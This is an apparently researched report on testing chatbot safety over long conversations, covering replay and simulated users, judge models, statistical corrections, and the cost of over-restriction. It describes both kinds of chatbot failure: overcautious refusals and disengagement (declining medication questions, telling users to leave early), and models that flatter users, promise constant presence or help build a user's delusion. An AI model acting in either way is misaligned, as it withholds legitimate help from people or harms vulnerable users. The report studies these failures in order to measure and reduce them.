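Replay is a fair way to compare models because they all face the same history, as with Lee's transcript. It is also cheap once the passages are ready. Moore and colleagues spent between $34 and $228 on a single run of each model, including the cost of the judge.

The drawback is that nothing the tested model writes can affect the conversation. In the fictional medication conversation from earlier, the chatbot had promised by turn 40 that it would always be there. Suppose a tester replays this conversation with a newer model, which kindly declines to make the promise and asks the user whether she has a friend she could talk to. The judge gives this reply a good score. But at turn 41 the transcript still contains the old promise, and the user thanks the model for it without having seen the question about a friend.

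A replay can therefore be too hard on a model that would have prevented the problem early, or too easy on one that would have made things worse than the original chatbot did. SIM-VAIL's experiment with safer replies suggests that one better answer changes the next few turns only modestly, but a model that answers better at every turn could have a much larger effect.

Replay may also put a model in a position it would never reach in its own conversations, as Moore and colleagues point out. To find out whether the model would let a conversation go wrong in the first place, the tester must have the model write its own replies.

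### ChatGPT and the model behind it

SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval both test models through APIs. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether API testing gives the same results as testing the product people use. They wrote up 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, symptoms of mania or psychosis, and pseudo-scientific theories, and ran each one on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. This made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2 played the user in every conversation. In the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants pasted in each message by hand.

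OpenAI's documentation described the API versions as a way to evaluate the models used in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the difference was smaller. An API test would have made GPT-4o look more dangerous than it was for ChatGPT users, and made GPT-5 look safer than it was.

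No fixed correction can turn an API score into a product score if the error changes direction between models. The study doesn't show what caused the differences. ChatGPT may have had different standing instructions or extra filters, and OpenAI also used a router that sent some sensitive messages to a different model.

The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour on these prompts. In October, under the same name, it showed roughly the reverse. With only 14 conversations in each condition, the exact ratios are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a complete reversal. Testers should therefore always report the date and exact version with a result, and repeat a few conversations before relying on an old score.

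Developers can avoid pasting messages by hand by running automated tests on the complete product, but outsiders often can't. The 28 ChatGPT conversations in this study required 560 pasted messages, which would take 28 hours at three minutes per message, including scoring. An outside auditor could run most conversations through the API and repeat 20 or 30 of them in the product. If the results differ, the auditor should rely on those from the product.

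### Memory across sessions

Many chatbots can carry information from one conversation to the next, but none of these studies tested that. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one test wouldn't affect another. They suspect that memory makes delusions worse, but the effect may depend on what the chatbot remembers. Remembering a user's psychosis could help it recognise a warning sign that would look harmless in a new chat, but it might resume the delusion if it remembers only that the user likes to call it Anima.

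In a simple test, the tester would open two new accounts, one with memory on and one with it off, and hold the same four conversations on each, spread over different days. The tester would then ask both the same question in a fifth chat. The tester should also read whatever the product has saved, if it is visible, because a bad reply might come from a bad summary. Each repetition needs new accounts, or the chatbot will remember the previous test.

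Testers who have only API access can simulate memory by putting a summary of earlier conversations in the system prompt. They should report that the memory was simulated, because a real product may store different details.

### A proposal: eight conditions and one question

The design below is a proposal, not an established test. It combines two conversation lengths, two tones, and the presence or absence of identity reframing, for a total of eight conditions. Every conversation ends with the same question in the same words, such as the woman's earlier request for approval to stop her medication.

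| Turns, including the question | User's tone | Identity reframing | Matched benign conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Neutral | No | 3 neutral turns |
| 3 | Neutral | Yes | 3 neutral turns with open role-play |
| 3 | Warm | No | 3 warm turns |
| 3 | Warm | Yes | 3 warm turns with open role-play |
| 20 | Neutral | No | 20 neutral turns |
| 20 | Neutral | Yes | 20 neutral turns with open role-play |
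| 20 | Warm | No | 20 warm turns |
| 20 | Warm | Yes | 20 warm turns with open role-play |

The benign conversations use open role-play instead of identity reframing and end with a legitimate question, such as what to ask a doctor about stopping the medication safely. A model that answers the test question well but refuses the legitimate one has become over-restrictive.

The conditions should differ only in the ways shown in the table. If the long conversation mentions side effects and a doctor who doesn't listen, the short one has to mention them too. Otherwise the model might reasonably answer differently at turn 20 because it has more information about her. The identity claim should come immediately before the final question in both long and short conversations, so that it is equally recent. Conversations without the claim need an ordinary message of similar length in that position.

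A simulated user can write the other messages from an outline, covering the same topics in the same order, while the tested model writes its own replies. The tester can then replay some of the finished conversations to several models for a fair comparison. For a product with many troubled users, it makes sense to replace warmth with distress, or to run the test once with each.

With 25 conversations in each condition, there are 200 test conversations and 200 benign ones. At the reading speed assumed earlier, one person could read all of them in about 69 hours. The effect of length is

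average failure rate in the four long conditions − average failure rate in the four short conditions.

The same calculation works for tone and identity reframing, and each uses all 200 test conversations. If about a fifth of the conversations fail, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Comparing just two conditions of 25 conversations would give a margin of about 22 points. The margin is also about 22 points when testing whether warmth and identity reframing are worse together than their separate effects would suggest, so a pilot of this size would detect only a large extra effect. If there are signs of one in the pilot, the tester should run more conversations in those conditions.

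### Protecting the people involved

Real conversations make good tests because they are personal, but that also makes them difficult to use responsibly. Moore and colleagues collected logs directly from the participants and had approval from a university ethics board. But people also write to chatbots about their relatives, colleagues and doctors, who haven't agreed to have these conversations used. Participants should know that companies may run their words through many models and be able to withdraw, especially if they were unwell when they wrote the messages.

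Removing identifying details takes human review as well as software. Moore and colleagues first used a program to find and replace these details, then had people read the passages and remove what it had missed. They couldn't do this reliably for the longer histories, so they have kept those private. The paper is inconsistent about the shorter passages, with one statement that the evaluation data are not available and another that reviewed and anonymised parts are available under a data use agreement. The replacement names sometimes included professional titles, which looked odd in a casual chat and could have revealed to a model that it was being tested.

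Simulated users avoid most of these privacy problems. They also let researchers apply pressures that would be wrong to try on a real person. A company shouldn't deliberately expose its customers to a chatbot it expects to encourage delusions, even to measure the harm.

The people who write, act out and read these conversations also need some protection. They may spend hours with suicidal or delusional material, or have to act affectionate and manipulative. They should know this before they agree, be free to refuse a subject, and have someone to talk to afterwards. Short sessions help. The doctors who rated SIM-VAIL exchanges typically read 16 in 22 minutes, and most did only one session. Role-players shouldn't have to use their own traumas as material.

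Weilnhammer and colleagues published their simulated conversations, scores and user profiles, and anyone can browse the conversations online. A tester using the eight-condition design could publish half of the benign conversations but should keep the test conversations private, for the reasons given earlier. The tester should also keep private any real person's history that they can't reliably anonymise.

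## Scoring a whole conversation

To score the 20 replies in a 20-turn test conversation, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, who judges it, whether the judge reads single replies or the whole conversation, and how to summarise the judgements. Testers who decide differently can get very different results from the same transcripts.

### What counts as a failure

In the conversation about stopping medication, the clearest failure is a reply that approves the woman's plan. A stricter tester might also fail a reply that promises always to be there or guarantees she will be fine.

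Cheng and colleagues used a strict standard of this kind, ending a conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed any of six boundaries, which ranged from endorsing self-harm to giving an absolute guarantee. The chatbots crossed at least one boundary in about 87% of conversations, but roughly half of these breaches were guarantees. A tester who considers guarantees a minor fault would have let those conversations continue and might have reported a much lower rate. Because the study ended them at the guarantee, nobody can tell how many would have led to a worse breach.

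Researchers disagree even about what a good reply looks like. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) uses seven yes-or-no questions, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, to score replies to people with psychosis. One question penalises replies that challenge the user's delusion, because the user may respond by looking for more evidence. Nicholls and colleagues, who replayed Lee's transcript, counted questioning the belief as safe behaviour, so the same reply could be scored as safe in one study and unsafe in the other.

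A reply also scores worse on the seven questions if it gives any practical advice other than a referral, or if it encourages the user to keep talking. That may be right for someone in acute psychosis, but many ordinary, kind replies to a lonely user would fail. Testers should write a separate standard for each harm, include examples of passing and failing replies, and have clinicians approve it before anyone sees the results.

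Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer consistently than ratings on a ten-point scale, but the answers don't distinguish a careless promise from a dangerous instruction. A reasonable compromise is to ask yes-or-no questions about every reply and have people rate only the failures for severity.

### When people disagree

Human judges can disagree badly if the standard is vague. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), four trained psychology students independently rated 449 chatbot replies. One task was to mark where a chatbot first told the user to stop the conversation and see a mental-health professional. The students' agreement on this was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

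The students had understood the instruction differently. It didn't make clear whether to count replies that recommended treatment without telling the user to leave the chatbot. The researchers wrote two separate definitions, and one person recoded all the marked replies. A second person then recoded a fifth of them and agreed with the first in 95.3% of cases on whether the chatbot had advised the user to limit or stop using it. When raters disagree this much, a tester should check the wording of the standard before blaming the raters.

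### Using a model as the judge

Most large tests use a model as the judge, and Reese and colleagues measured how well this works for psychosis. They adapted 16 user messages from published case descriptions and collected replies from four models. Two people each answered the seven questions about all 64 replies, making 448 judgements each, and settled disagreements by discussion. Three other models then answered the same questions.

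The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two judges would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.80 before their discussion. Compared with their final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.74, so pooling them was no better than using the best one, but it would still have helped a tester who didn't know which model was best.

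Agreement also depended on the question. The vote matched the people almost perfectly on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help (0.97), but poorly on whether it had embellished a delusion (0.34). A judge with a good overall kappa can therefore still be unreliable on the behaviour a tester cares about.

The study is small, and neither rater had clinical training, though clinicians had advised them. The judges also saw only single replies to people with clear symptoms. Their scores may differ in long conversations, where the warning signs are less obvious.

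Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second judge, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that the number of attempts a test allows and the choice of judge can also change the order of results.

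### Why 0.98 isn't better than 0.566

The judge in DelusionEval, the test that replays real users' chat logs, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.566 and an accuracy of 77.9%. SIM-VAIL, the test with 30 kinds of simulated user, reported an AUC of 0.98 for its judge. These figures measure different things on different material, so they don't show which judge is better.

Accuracy is the share of labels on which the judge matched the people. If DelusionEval's two figures describe the same labels, chance agreement must have been

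(0.779 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566) ≈ 0.49.

Random labelling with the same proportions of yes and no would therefore have matched the people's labels about half the time. The judge's agreement with people was a little over halfway between that level and a perfect match.

DelusionEval's judge rates each reply from 0 to 10, and Moore and colleagues convert the rating to a yes or no using a different cutoff for each behaviour. They chose the cutoffs to make a "yes" as trustworthy as possible, which usually means missing more real cases. The figures for agreement with people also seem to come from the earlier chat-log study, in which a Gemini model did the labelling. DelusionEval used GPT-5.1, which may agree with people more or less often.

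AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen bad reply a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't involve a cutoff, so a judge with a perfect AUC can still miss every failure. This would happen if the judge gave every bad reply a 4 and every good reply a 2, but the tester failed only replies that scored 7 or more.

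SIM-VAIL's judge was also tested on easier material. Weilnhammer and colleagues told Grok 4 to write replies that would score either 1 or 10 for a particular risk, and gave it the judge's own description of that risk. The judge had to tell the two groups apart. All the replies answered the first message of a conversation. The AUC of 0.98 shows that the judge can recognise extreme examples written from its own risk descriptions. It doesn't show how the judge handles a reply like Gemini's to Lee, which told him to keep taking his medication, but for a delusional reason.

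A second judge model rescored all the SIM-VAIL conversations, and its overall risk scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the first judge's. This is better evidence because it covers the real test conversations, but both models could make the same mistakes.

Even two kappas can be hard to compare if failures are more common in one test than in the other. Take a judge that catches 80% of failures and clears 95% of good replies. If half of the replies are failures, it agrees with people 87.5% of the time and has a kappa of 0.75. If only 2% are failures, it agrees 94.7% of the time, but its kappa falls to 0.36. The judge is just as good at recognizing both kinds of reply, but because failures are rare, most of its flags are false alarms. Testers should report the share of failures caught and the share of good replies cleared alongside any kappa.

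### Single replies or the whole conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues had their judge score each turn separately and then the conversation as a whole. The average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the whole-conversation score, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in that score. Some of the rest may be noise, and some may reflect harm visible only across several replies, such as repeated reassurance that keeps a compulsion going.

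Whole-conversation scores can also miss failures. In the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and never again as the user's condition got worse. A judge who asked only whether the chatbot had ever suggested help would pass both.

It makes sense to score both individual replies and the whole conversation. The judge who scores a reply should also see the messages before it, as in DelusionEval, because a reply like "yes, go ahead" can't be judged without them. A separate reading of the whole conversation can cover changes over time, such as the user relying more on the chatbot or the chatbot dropping a concern it had raised earlier.

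### Four summaries of the same conversation

Once each reply has a score, the tester can report the share of failed replies, the turn of the first failure, the severity of the worst reply, or whether the model recovered. The four invented conversations below each have ten turns, with severity rated from 0 (no failure) to 3 (severe).

| Conversation | Failed replies | First failure | Worst reply | Recovery |
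|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one slip, then a correction | 1 of 10 | Turn 3 | 1 | Yes, from turn 4 |
| B: a slide near the end | 3 of 10 | Turn 8 | 2 | None by turn 10 |
| C: good until a dangerous last reply | 1 of 10 | Turn 10 | 3 | Too late to tell |
| D: small promises throughout | 5 of 10 | Turn 2 | 1 | Brief, with repeated relapses |

A and C are equally good by the share of failed replies. C looks best by the turn of first failure, but it contains the worst reply. Reports should put the worst reply first for suicide or weapons, where one reply can do enormous harm. The share of failed replies is more useful for dependence, which builds up through repetition. The turn of first failure helps a tester decide how long the next tests should be.

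Testers need to define recovery, because one safe reply may just be a pause in unsafe behavior. Three safe replies in a row is a workable minimum. Testers should also record any later relapse.

Recovery is measurable only if the conversation continues after a failure. Stopping at the first failure also distorts the share of failed replies, since a conversation that first fails on turn 5 will always show one failure in five. SIM-VAIL's conversations could end early because of a failure, but Weilnhammer and colleagues still found a group in which the risk rose and then fell. A pass-or-fail score would have grouped these with conversations that kept getting worse.

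The share also depends on how the tester combines conversations. Moore and colleagues divide the number of flagged replies by the total number of replies, which gives longer histories more weight. This matters little when they are of similar length. But suppose a test has nine clean conversations of five turns and one of fifty turns with 25 failures. Then 26% of replies failed, but only one conversation in ten contained a failure. Reporting both figures avoids confusion.

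### When boundaries fail

Cheng and colleagues recorded the turn at which the chatbot first failed in conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, each with its own list of boundaries, and played the patients in conversations with three chatbots. The patients used the two styles described earlier, gradual escalation and adaptive pressure.

| Model | Conversations with a breach, gradual | Mean turn of first breach, gradual | Mean turn of first breach, adaptive |
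|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 4.02 |

The two styles led to almost the same breach rate, 87.3% for gradual pressure and 88% for adaptive pressure. But the first breach came much earlier under adaptive pressure, at turn 4.64 on average, compared with 9.21 under gradual pressure. A tester who recorded only whether each conversation had failed by turn 20 would have seen almost no difference between the two kinds of patient.

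The averages leave out conversations that never failed, which makes them misleading for comparing models. Under gradual pressure, Grok had the earliest average breach but also the fewest breaches. If we count every surviving conversation as failing at turn 21, the earliest turn still possible, the averages become 11.4 for Grok, 11.3 for Gemini and 9.4 for DeepSeek. Grok is then no worse than Gemini. It is better to report the share of conversations still safe after each turn, which also lets readers calculate the failure hazard.

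The same GPT-5.2 model planned the adaptive pressure and judged the replies. The researchers checked the logs for 20 profiles to make sure the recorded breaches met the criteria, but they report no agreement rate. This kind of check can find false alarms but is less suited to finding breaches the judge missed. The difference in timing is large enough that I would expect a better judge to find it too, but the exact breach rates are much less certain.

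### Classifying whole paths

A single turn number can't describe a model that detects a problem, later misses it, and then detects it again. Sterna and colleagues therefore classified the pattern of responses across the whole conversation. They sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one per simulated day, so each conversation had 30 turns. The user is at first stressed and worried about online tracking, then slowly develops delusions involving the AI.

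The four students rated each reply from 1, where the chatbot naively goes along with the user, to 4, where it consistently treats the situation as a mental-health problem. Their agreement was good, at 0.761. The researchers took the median rating for each day and noted when a model first reached 3, which they call clinical framing. They also noted when it first stayed at 4 for three days running and when it first advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

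| Path | Models | First clinical framing | First advice to step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature medicalisation and disengagement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | Never |
| Delayed and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | Days 21 to 29; never for Opus 3 |
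| Joint construction of the delusion | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never |

The classification separates failures that need different fixes. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 but never suggested that the user take a break, so training it to recognise psychosis earlier might not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro never recognised the problem. Claude Opus 3 swung between naive and clinical replies, and recording only the date of first recognition would hide this.

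The boundaries between the groups are less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 belong to none of the four, although they reached clinical framing on days 5 and 6, only two or three days after Haiku 4.5, which was labelled premature. Each model also went through the script only once, so a second run might put some of them in another group. The script also can't react to replies, so the user keeps writing for weeks after Haiku tells him to stop. Testers who use this method should run each script several times and publish the daily ratings along with the group names.

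### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors affect the reported failure rate in a predictable way, so the tester can correct for them. Take the judge that catches 80% of failures and clears 95% of good replies, and suppose it flags 12% of a model's replies. If the true failure rate is f, the judge flags 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

0.12 = 0.80f + 0.05(1 − f).

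Solving for f gives

f = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.093, or 9.3%.

Out of 1,000 replies, about 93 are real failures. The judge flags 75 of them, along with 45 good replies, for a total of 120.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Epidemiologists have long used it for imperfect medical tests. To apply it, the tester needs human-labelled replies, with enough failures and enough good replies to estimate both of the judge's rates. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge, getting a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points took about 200 labelled replies.

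The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare. If this judge flagged only 4% of replies, the formula would give a negative failure rate, because false alarms alone should lead it to flag about 5%. People would then have to read the flagged replies and a sample of the others.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one correction for several models can also create false differences between them. Suppose a second model writes more warmly, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its good replies instead of 5%. If the judge flags 12% of this model's replies too, its true failure rate is only 2.9%. Testers should therefore label some replies from every model they compare.

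False alarms distort the turn of first failure even more. If the judge wrongly flags each good reply with a 5% probability, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of flagging at least one reply in a flawless 20-turn conversation. Human reviewers should confirm the flags before anyone reports whether or when a conversation first failed.

### A thousand replies worth 149

Fifty conversations of 20 turns contain 1,000 replies, but the replies in one conversation tend to resemble each other. A model that has approved the woman's plan at turn 12 will probably stand by it at turn 13, so the tester learns little from the second failure. Treating the replies as 1,000 independent observations makes the result look more precise than it is.

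The within-conversation correlation measures how serious this is. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. At 0, replies from the same conversation are no more alike than any others. At 1, all the replies in a conversation get the same score, and the tester really has only 50 observations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard correction to safety tests. With 20 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, it gives

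1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

and 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149. The 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 2.6 times as wide as it first appears.

Lengthening conversations adds little precision. If the correlation stays at 0.3, extending all 50 conversations from 20 to 40 turns raises the effective sample size only from 149 to 157, while running 100 conversations of 20 turns raises it to 299. A tester who wants a more precise failure rate should run more conversations, and use longer ones only to find failures that come late.

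Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested how much this matters in practice by looking for links between 66 measurements of each turn and labels such as manipulation. Of 81 links that looked real when the analysis treated turns as independent, 34 disappeared after correction. The conversations came from only five people, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Schessl also surveyed about 30 published papers and found that 26 made no correction.

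Conversations from the same person can resemble each other too. DelusionEval's 589 histories come from 18 people, some of whom contributed far more than others. For several comparisons, Moore and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of people and then of their conversations. A tester who runs the same simulated user many times should use a similar method.

The example needs both corrections. A tester who ignored them would report a failure rate of 12%, give or take 2 percentage points. If people had labelled 100 failures and 100 good replies to check the judge, the corrected rate would be 9.3%, give or take about 9 points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, shows how to calculate such an interval by computer. To apply this method to conversations, the tester draws 50 whole conversations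 at random, allowing repeats, varies the judge's two rates within their uncertainty, and recalculates the corrected failure rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

### A score sheet for an invented model

The sheet below uses the same numbers for Model X. The model and all the results are invented. Each simulated user wants to stop a prescribed medication and repeatedly raises the subject.

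| Item | Model X (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version and setting | API version of 1 October 2026, with the product's system prompt and no memory |
| Conversations | 50 different simulated users, 20 turns each, no rewinding; conversations continued after a failure |
| Definition of failure | The reply approves stopping the medication or discourages the user from contacting the prescriber |
| Judge | One model; caught 80 of 100 failures and cleared 95 of 100 good replies that people had labelled |
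| Flagged replies | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Corrected share of failed replies | 9.3% (95% interval about 1% to 18%) |
| Flags that people confirmed | 75 of 120 |
| Conversations with a confirmed failure | 12 of 50, or 24% (95% interval about 14% to 37%) |
| Conversations with no confirmed failure so far | 96% after turn 5, 90% after turn 10, 76% after turn 20 |
| Worst confirmed reply in each conversation | None in 38, mild in 7, serious in 4, severe in 1 |
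| Recovery, meaning three safe replies in a row | 4 recovered and stayed safe, 2 recovered and relapsed, 4 never recovered, 2 failed too late to tell |
| Encouraged reliance on the chatbot | 6 of 20 conversations that people read in full, including 3 with no failed reply |
| Over-restriction | Scored separately on matched benign conversations |

The count of 12 conversations is a minimum, because the judge misses a fifth of failed replies and people checked only the replies it flagged. The four conversations in which the model never recovered contain 52 of the 75 confirmed failures. Model X's developer should start by reading those four and the one with the severe reply.

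## Measuring the cost to helpfulness and user autonomy

Model X's developer could remove every failure from that score sheet by training the model to refuse all questions about medication. The model would then never approve of a user stopping a drug, but it also wouldn't tell users which side effects to mention to a doctor. Only the last row, over-restriction, would show this problem, and the developer can fill in that row only by running conversations in which nothing is wrong.

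### Ordinary users who resemble test cases

Over-restriction mainly hurts people whose harmless conversations look like the ones in safety tests. The examples in this table are invented.

| Legitimate conversation | Possible misreading | Over-restrictive reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widow says she still talks to her husband at night | Delusion | Suggests an assessment for psychosis | Asks about him and whether the talks comfort her |
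| A believer says God answered her prayer | Delusion or grandiosity | Lectures her on the lack of evidence | Discusses the prayer in terms of her faith, without claiming to confirm it |
| A novelist wants a cult leader to sound persuasive | Manipulation | Refuses, or adds a warning to every scene | Writes a persuasive cult leader |
| A married man wonders whether he is gay | Mental-health crisis | Refers him to a therapist and drops the subject | Helps him think it through without giving a verdict |
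| A student asks whether the model could be conscious | Identity reframing | Repeats a stock denial | Explains the main arguments and what remains uncertain |

A crude scoring standard would push a model towards the third column. Under the seven-question standard for psychosis, a reply loses marks for encouraging the user to keep talking, though the widow may need that encouragement. If a developer tries to prevent identity reframing by training a model never to discuss its own nature, the model will also end the student's conversation.

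Written rules can have the same effect. Anthropic publishes Claude's standing instructions on its *System Prompts* page, and the version of 16 April 2026 includes such a rule. If someone mentions distress or a difficult experience and asks about something a person could use for self-harm, such as a medication, Claude should withhold the information and talk about the distress instead. This makes sense for someone who may be planning an overdose, but taken literally, it also prevents Claude from telling a grieving son what his father's heart medication was for.

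A model that only tells people to see a professional can also leave them without help. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of about 38,000 conversations, some people said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

Training a model to push back can make it safer but also more annoying. Anthropic replayed older conversations in which Claude might have been flattering the user, and checked whether newer models changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Haiku would rank best of the three on this test alone, but Anthropic attributes its lead to training that emphasised pushback. The company found that this pushback could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was also the model that told Sterna and colleagues' simulated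 user to step away from the chatbot on day 3, which they called premature.

A model can still be both warm and safe, since the safer models in Lee's case used the rapport in the transcript to urge him to seek help.

### Over-restriction across several turns

Researchers still often measure over-restriction with single prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), published in August, uses two sets of harmless prompts that sound sensitive, one with 962 prompts and the other with 214. A judge model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and

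over-refusal rate = (direct refusals + indirect refusals) / scored prompts.

This measure misses a model that answers the widow kindly at turn 1 but coldly at turn 20. It also counts a lecture as a success if the model eventually answers the question.

Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show why testing with single prompts isn't enough. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless single requests, such as questions about prevention research. In conversations over several turns, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. The multi-turn test counts both refusing too much and sharing too much as failures, so the other 14% could be too cautious, too permissive or a mixture. A developer needs a separate figure for each fault because they require opposite corrections.

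Longer harmless conversations are fairly easy to build. *TRACE* starts with a harmless prompt on a sensitive topic and uses a model to write up to three earlier turns leading towards it. These conversations of at most four turns are long enough to check whether a model refuses a harmless question because the conversation has been getting darker.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested models on 30 conversation scenarios of 20 prompts each, and people rated every reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. It found that a model's replies could gradually depart from the expected ones, and that these departures accumulated and increased refusals. But the models saw only the current prompt and their own last four replies. By turn 20, they could no longer see the original scenario, which might have explained why the question was harmless. The test therefore provides little evidence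 about chatbots that can read the whole conversation.

The most informative study is *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which measures whether users can recover from a refusal. Each of its 5,970 simulated conversations starts with a question that sounds harmful but has a harmless purpose, which the user then explains. The 14 models' first replies provided 10.5% to 37.6% of the information the user legitimately needed, compared with 25.1% to 72.1% when the user stated the purpose in the first message. Thirteen of the models ended up providing more when the user explained the purpose over several turns than when the user stated it at the start.

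That is less reassuring than it sounds, because several replies can hold more information than one. Real users may also give up after the first refusal, especially if they were embarrassed to ask.

The study also found that conversations in which the model refused outright at the first turn ended up about as harmful as the others, so the early refusal had no lasting safety benefit. If that holds more widely, such refusals annoy honest users and do little for safety. But a dishonest user could claim the same harmless purpose as an honest one, so a model shouldn't treat an explanation as proof of intent.

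None of these tests covers grief, faith or long friendly conversations, but the matched benign conversations in the eight-condition design can. Coldness is hard to judge from one reply, so judges should compare an early and a late reply from the same conversation without knowing which is which. Including novelists, chaplains or bereaved people among the judges would help, because they may notice condescension that a safety researcher would miss.

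Suppose a developer runs all 400 conversations before and after a safety update. Failures fall from 40 to 20 of the 200 test conversations, a drop of 10 percentage points, give or take 7. Over-restriction rises from 6 to 22 of the 200 benign ones, an increase of 8 points, give or take 5. Both changes are probably real, but the developer can't just subtract one from the other, because far more people have harmless conversations than dangerous ones.

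### Why most flagged users are not at risk

Suppose that 0.07% of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector catches 95% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. Out of a million users, 700 are at risk and the detector flags 665 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. The share of flagged users who are really at risk is

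665 / (665 + 9,993) ≈ 6.2%.

Each detector in the table catches 95% of the people at risk. Even so, about 94% of the people flagged by the detector described here are not at risk. That share depends heavily on how common the problem is and how often the detector raises a false alarm.

| Users at risk | Others correctly cleared | Users flagged per million | Flagged users who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
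| 0.07% | 99% | 10,658 | 6% |
| 0.07% | 99.9% | 1,664 | 40% |
| 0.7% | 99% | 16,580 | 40% |
| 0.7% | 99.9% | 7,643 | 87% |

The higher rate is worth considering because the true rate could be well above OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post that criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that this is at most a tenth of the rate of these conditions in the general population. Either the detector misses most cases, or most people with these conditions don't reveal them to ChatGPT, in which case a better detector wouldn't find them either.

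For each person at risk, the detector in the original example also flags about 15 people who are fine. A response to the flag is worthwhile only if it helps the person at risk more than about 15 times as much as it harms each of the others. A gentle question can easily meet that standard. If the model asks the widow how she has been coping, she loses a few seconds and may be glad to be asked. Telling her that she shows signs of psychosis could humiliate her and discourage her from asking anyone for help. A refusal is hard to justify even for the person at risk, who may take it as a rejection.

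A mild response, such as a question, also gives the model more information. If the user's answer worked as a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, 632 people at risk and 100 others would still be flagged, and 86% of the flags would be correct. The true figure would be lower because real tests won't be independent, since a widow who sounded deluded once may well sound deluded again. Still, it makes sense for a model to start with a question and respond more strongly only as the evidence grows.

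This argument applies to weak and ambiguous signs. If a user writes that she has just taken an overdose, the base rate for all users hardly matters, and the model should direct her to emergency help immediately.

The same reasoning applies to the invented safety update. Suppose that, out of a million users, the 700 at risk and 60,000 others each have one sensitive personal conversation. A 10-point drop in the failure rate prevents 70 failures among the at-risk users. An 8-point rise in over-restriction makes the assistant too restrictive in 4,800 harmless conversations, or about 69 for each failure prevented. That could be a good trade if the failures involve suicide, but it is a bad one if they are mostly excessive compliments.

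### Paternalism and impaired judgement

Safeguards can restrict adults who didn't ask for protection. They are normally free to hold strange beliefs, take risks and choose whom they spend time with, and a chatbot usually knows too little about their lives to overrule them. Companies also have reasons to be cautious that have little to do with users' interests. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* suggests that OpenAI is too concerned with avoiding blame and not concerned enough with helping people.

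Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, make a more careful version of this argument. They think people have to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for a user's may disempower the user even when the aim is to help. They don't regard deference as a problem in itself, since patients defer to doctors and some adults willingly enter relationships where someone else has authority.

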